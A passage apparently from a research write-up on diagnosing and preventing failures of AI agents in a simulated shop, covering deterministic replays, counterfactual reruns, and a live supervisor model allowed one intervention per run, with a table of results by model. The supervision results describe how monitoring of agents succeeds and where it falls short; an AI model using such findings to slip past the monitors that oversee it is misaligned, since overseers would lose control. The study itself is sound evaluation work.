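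The saved states had left out the position in the random-number sequence, so the tools failed at different moments in the copies. Saving that position removed every difference. A fixed program chose the actions, and its final results never changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much such differences affect language-model agents. But it does show that researchers should compare copies with the original run as well as with each other.

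Changing only the agent's history can also create an impossible situation. If the Booker has already paid and the harness changes the fare in the Booker's context to 420, the Booker sees a fare above the limit next to a completed payment. The rerun then tests how the Booker handles that contradiction. To test the misreading, the rerun has to start before the payment or restore the traveller's account too, which is possible in a simulation but not with a real airline.

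### From explaining a failure to preventing it

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models that can repair a finished run can step in while it is still going. The live supervisor saw each irreversible action before it happened, could replace one action per run, and didn't know whether the run would fail. The researchers mixed in 25 runs that were going to succeed. These are the average effects on the 62 failing runs, in percentage points of success:

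| Model | Finished run | Live run | Healthy runs interrupted, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 |

This is encouraging for recent models, which intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and did no measurable harm in the few healthy runs they interrupted. The setting was favourable, however. The shop had exact records and written rules, and the researchers kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat, which excludes chance errors that a retry might fix.

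Only GPT-6.1 Sol did clearly worse when supervising live than when reviewing the finished run. It often intervened before the step it blamed in review, and 81% of its live interventions made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action. The agent then had the right information but could still make the same mistake later, after the supervisor had used its only intervention.
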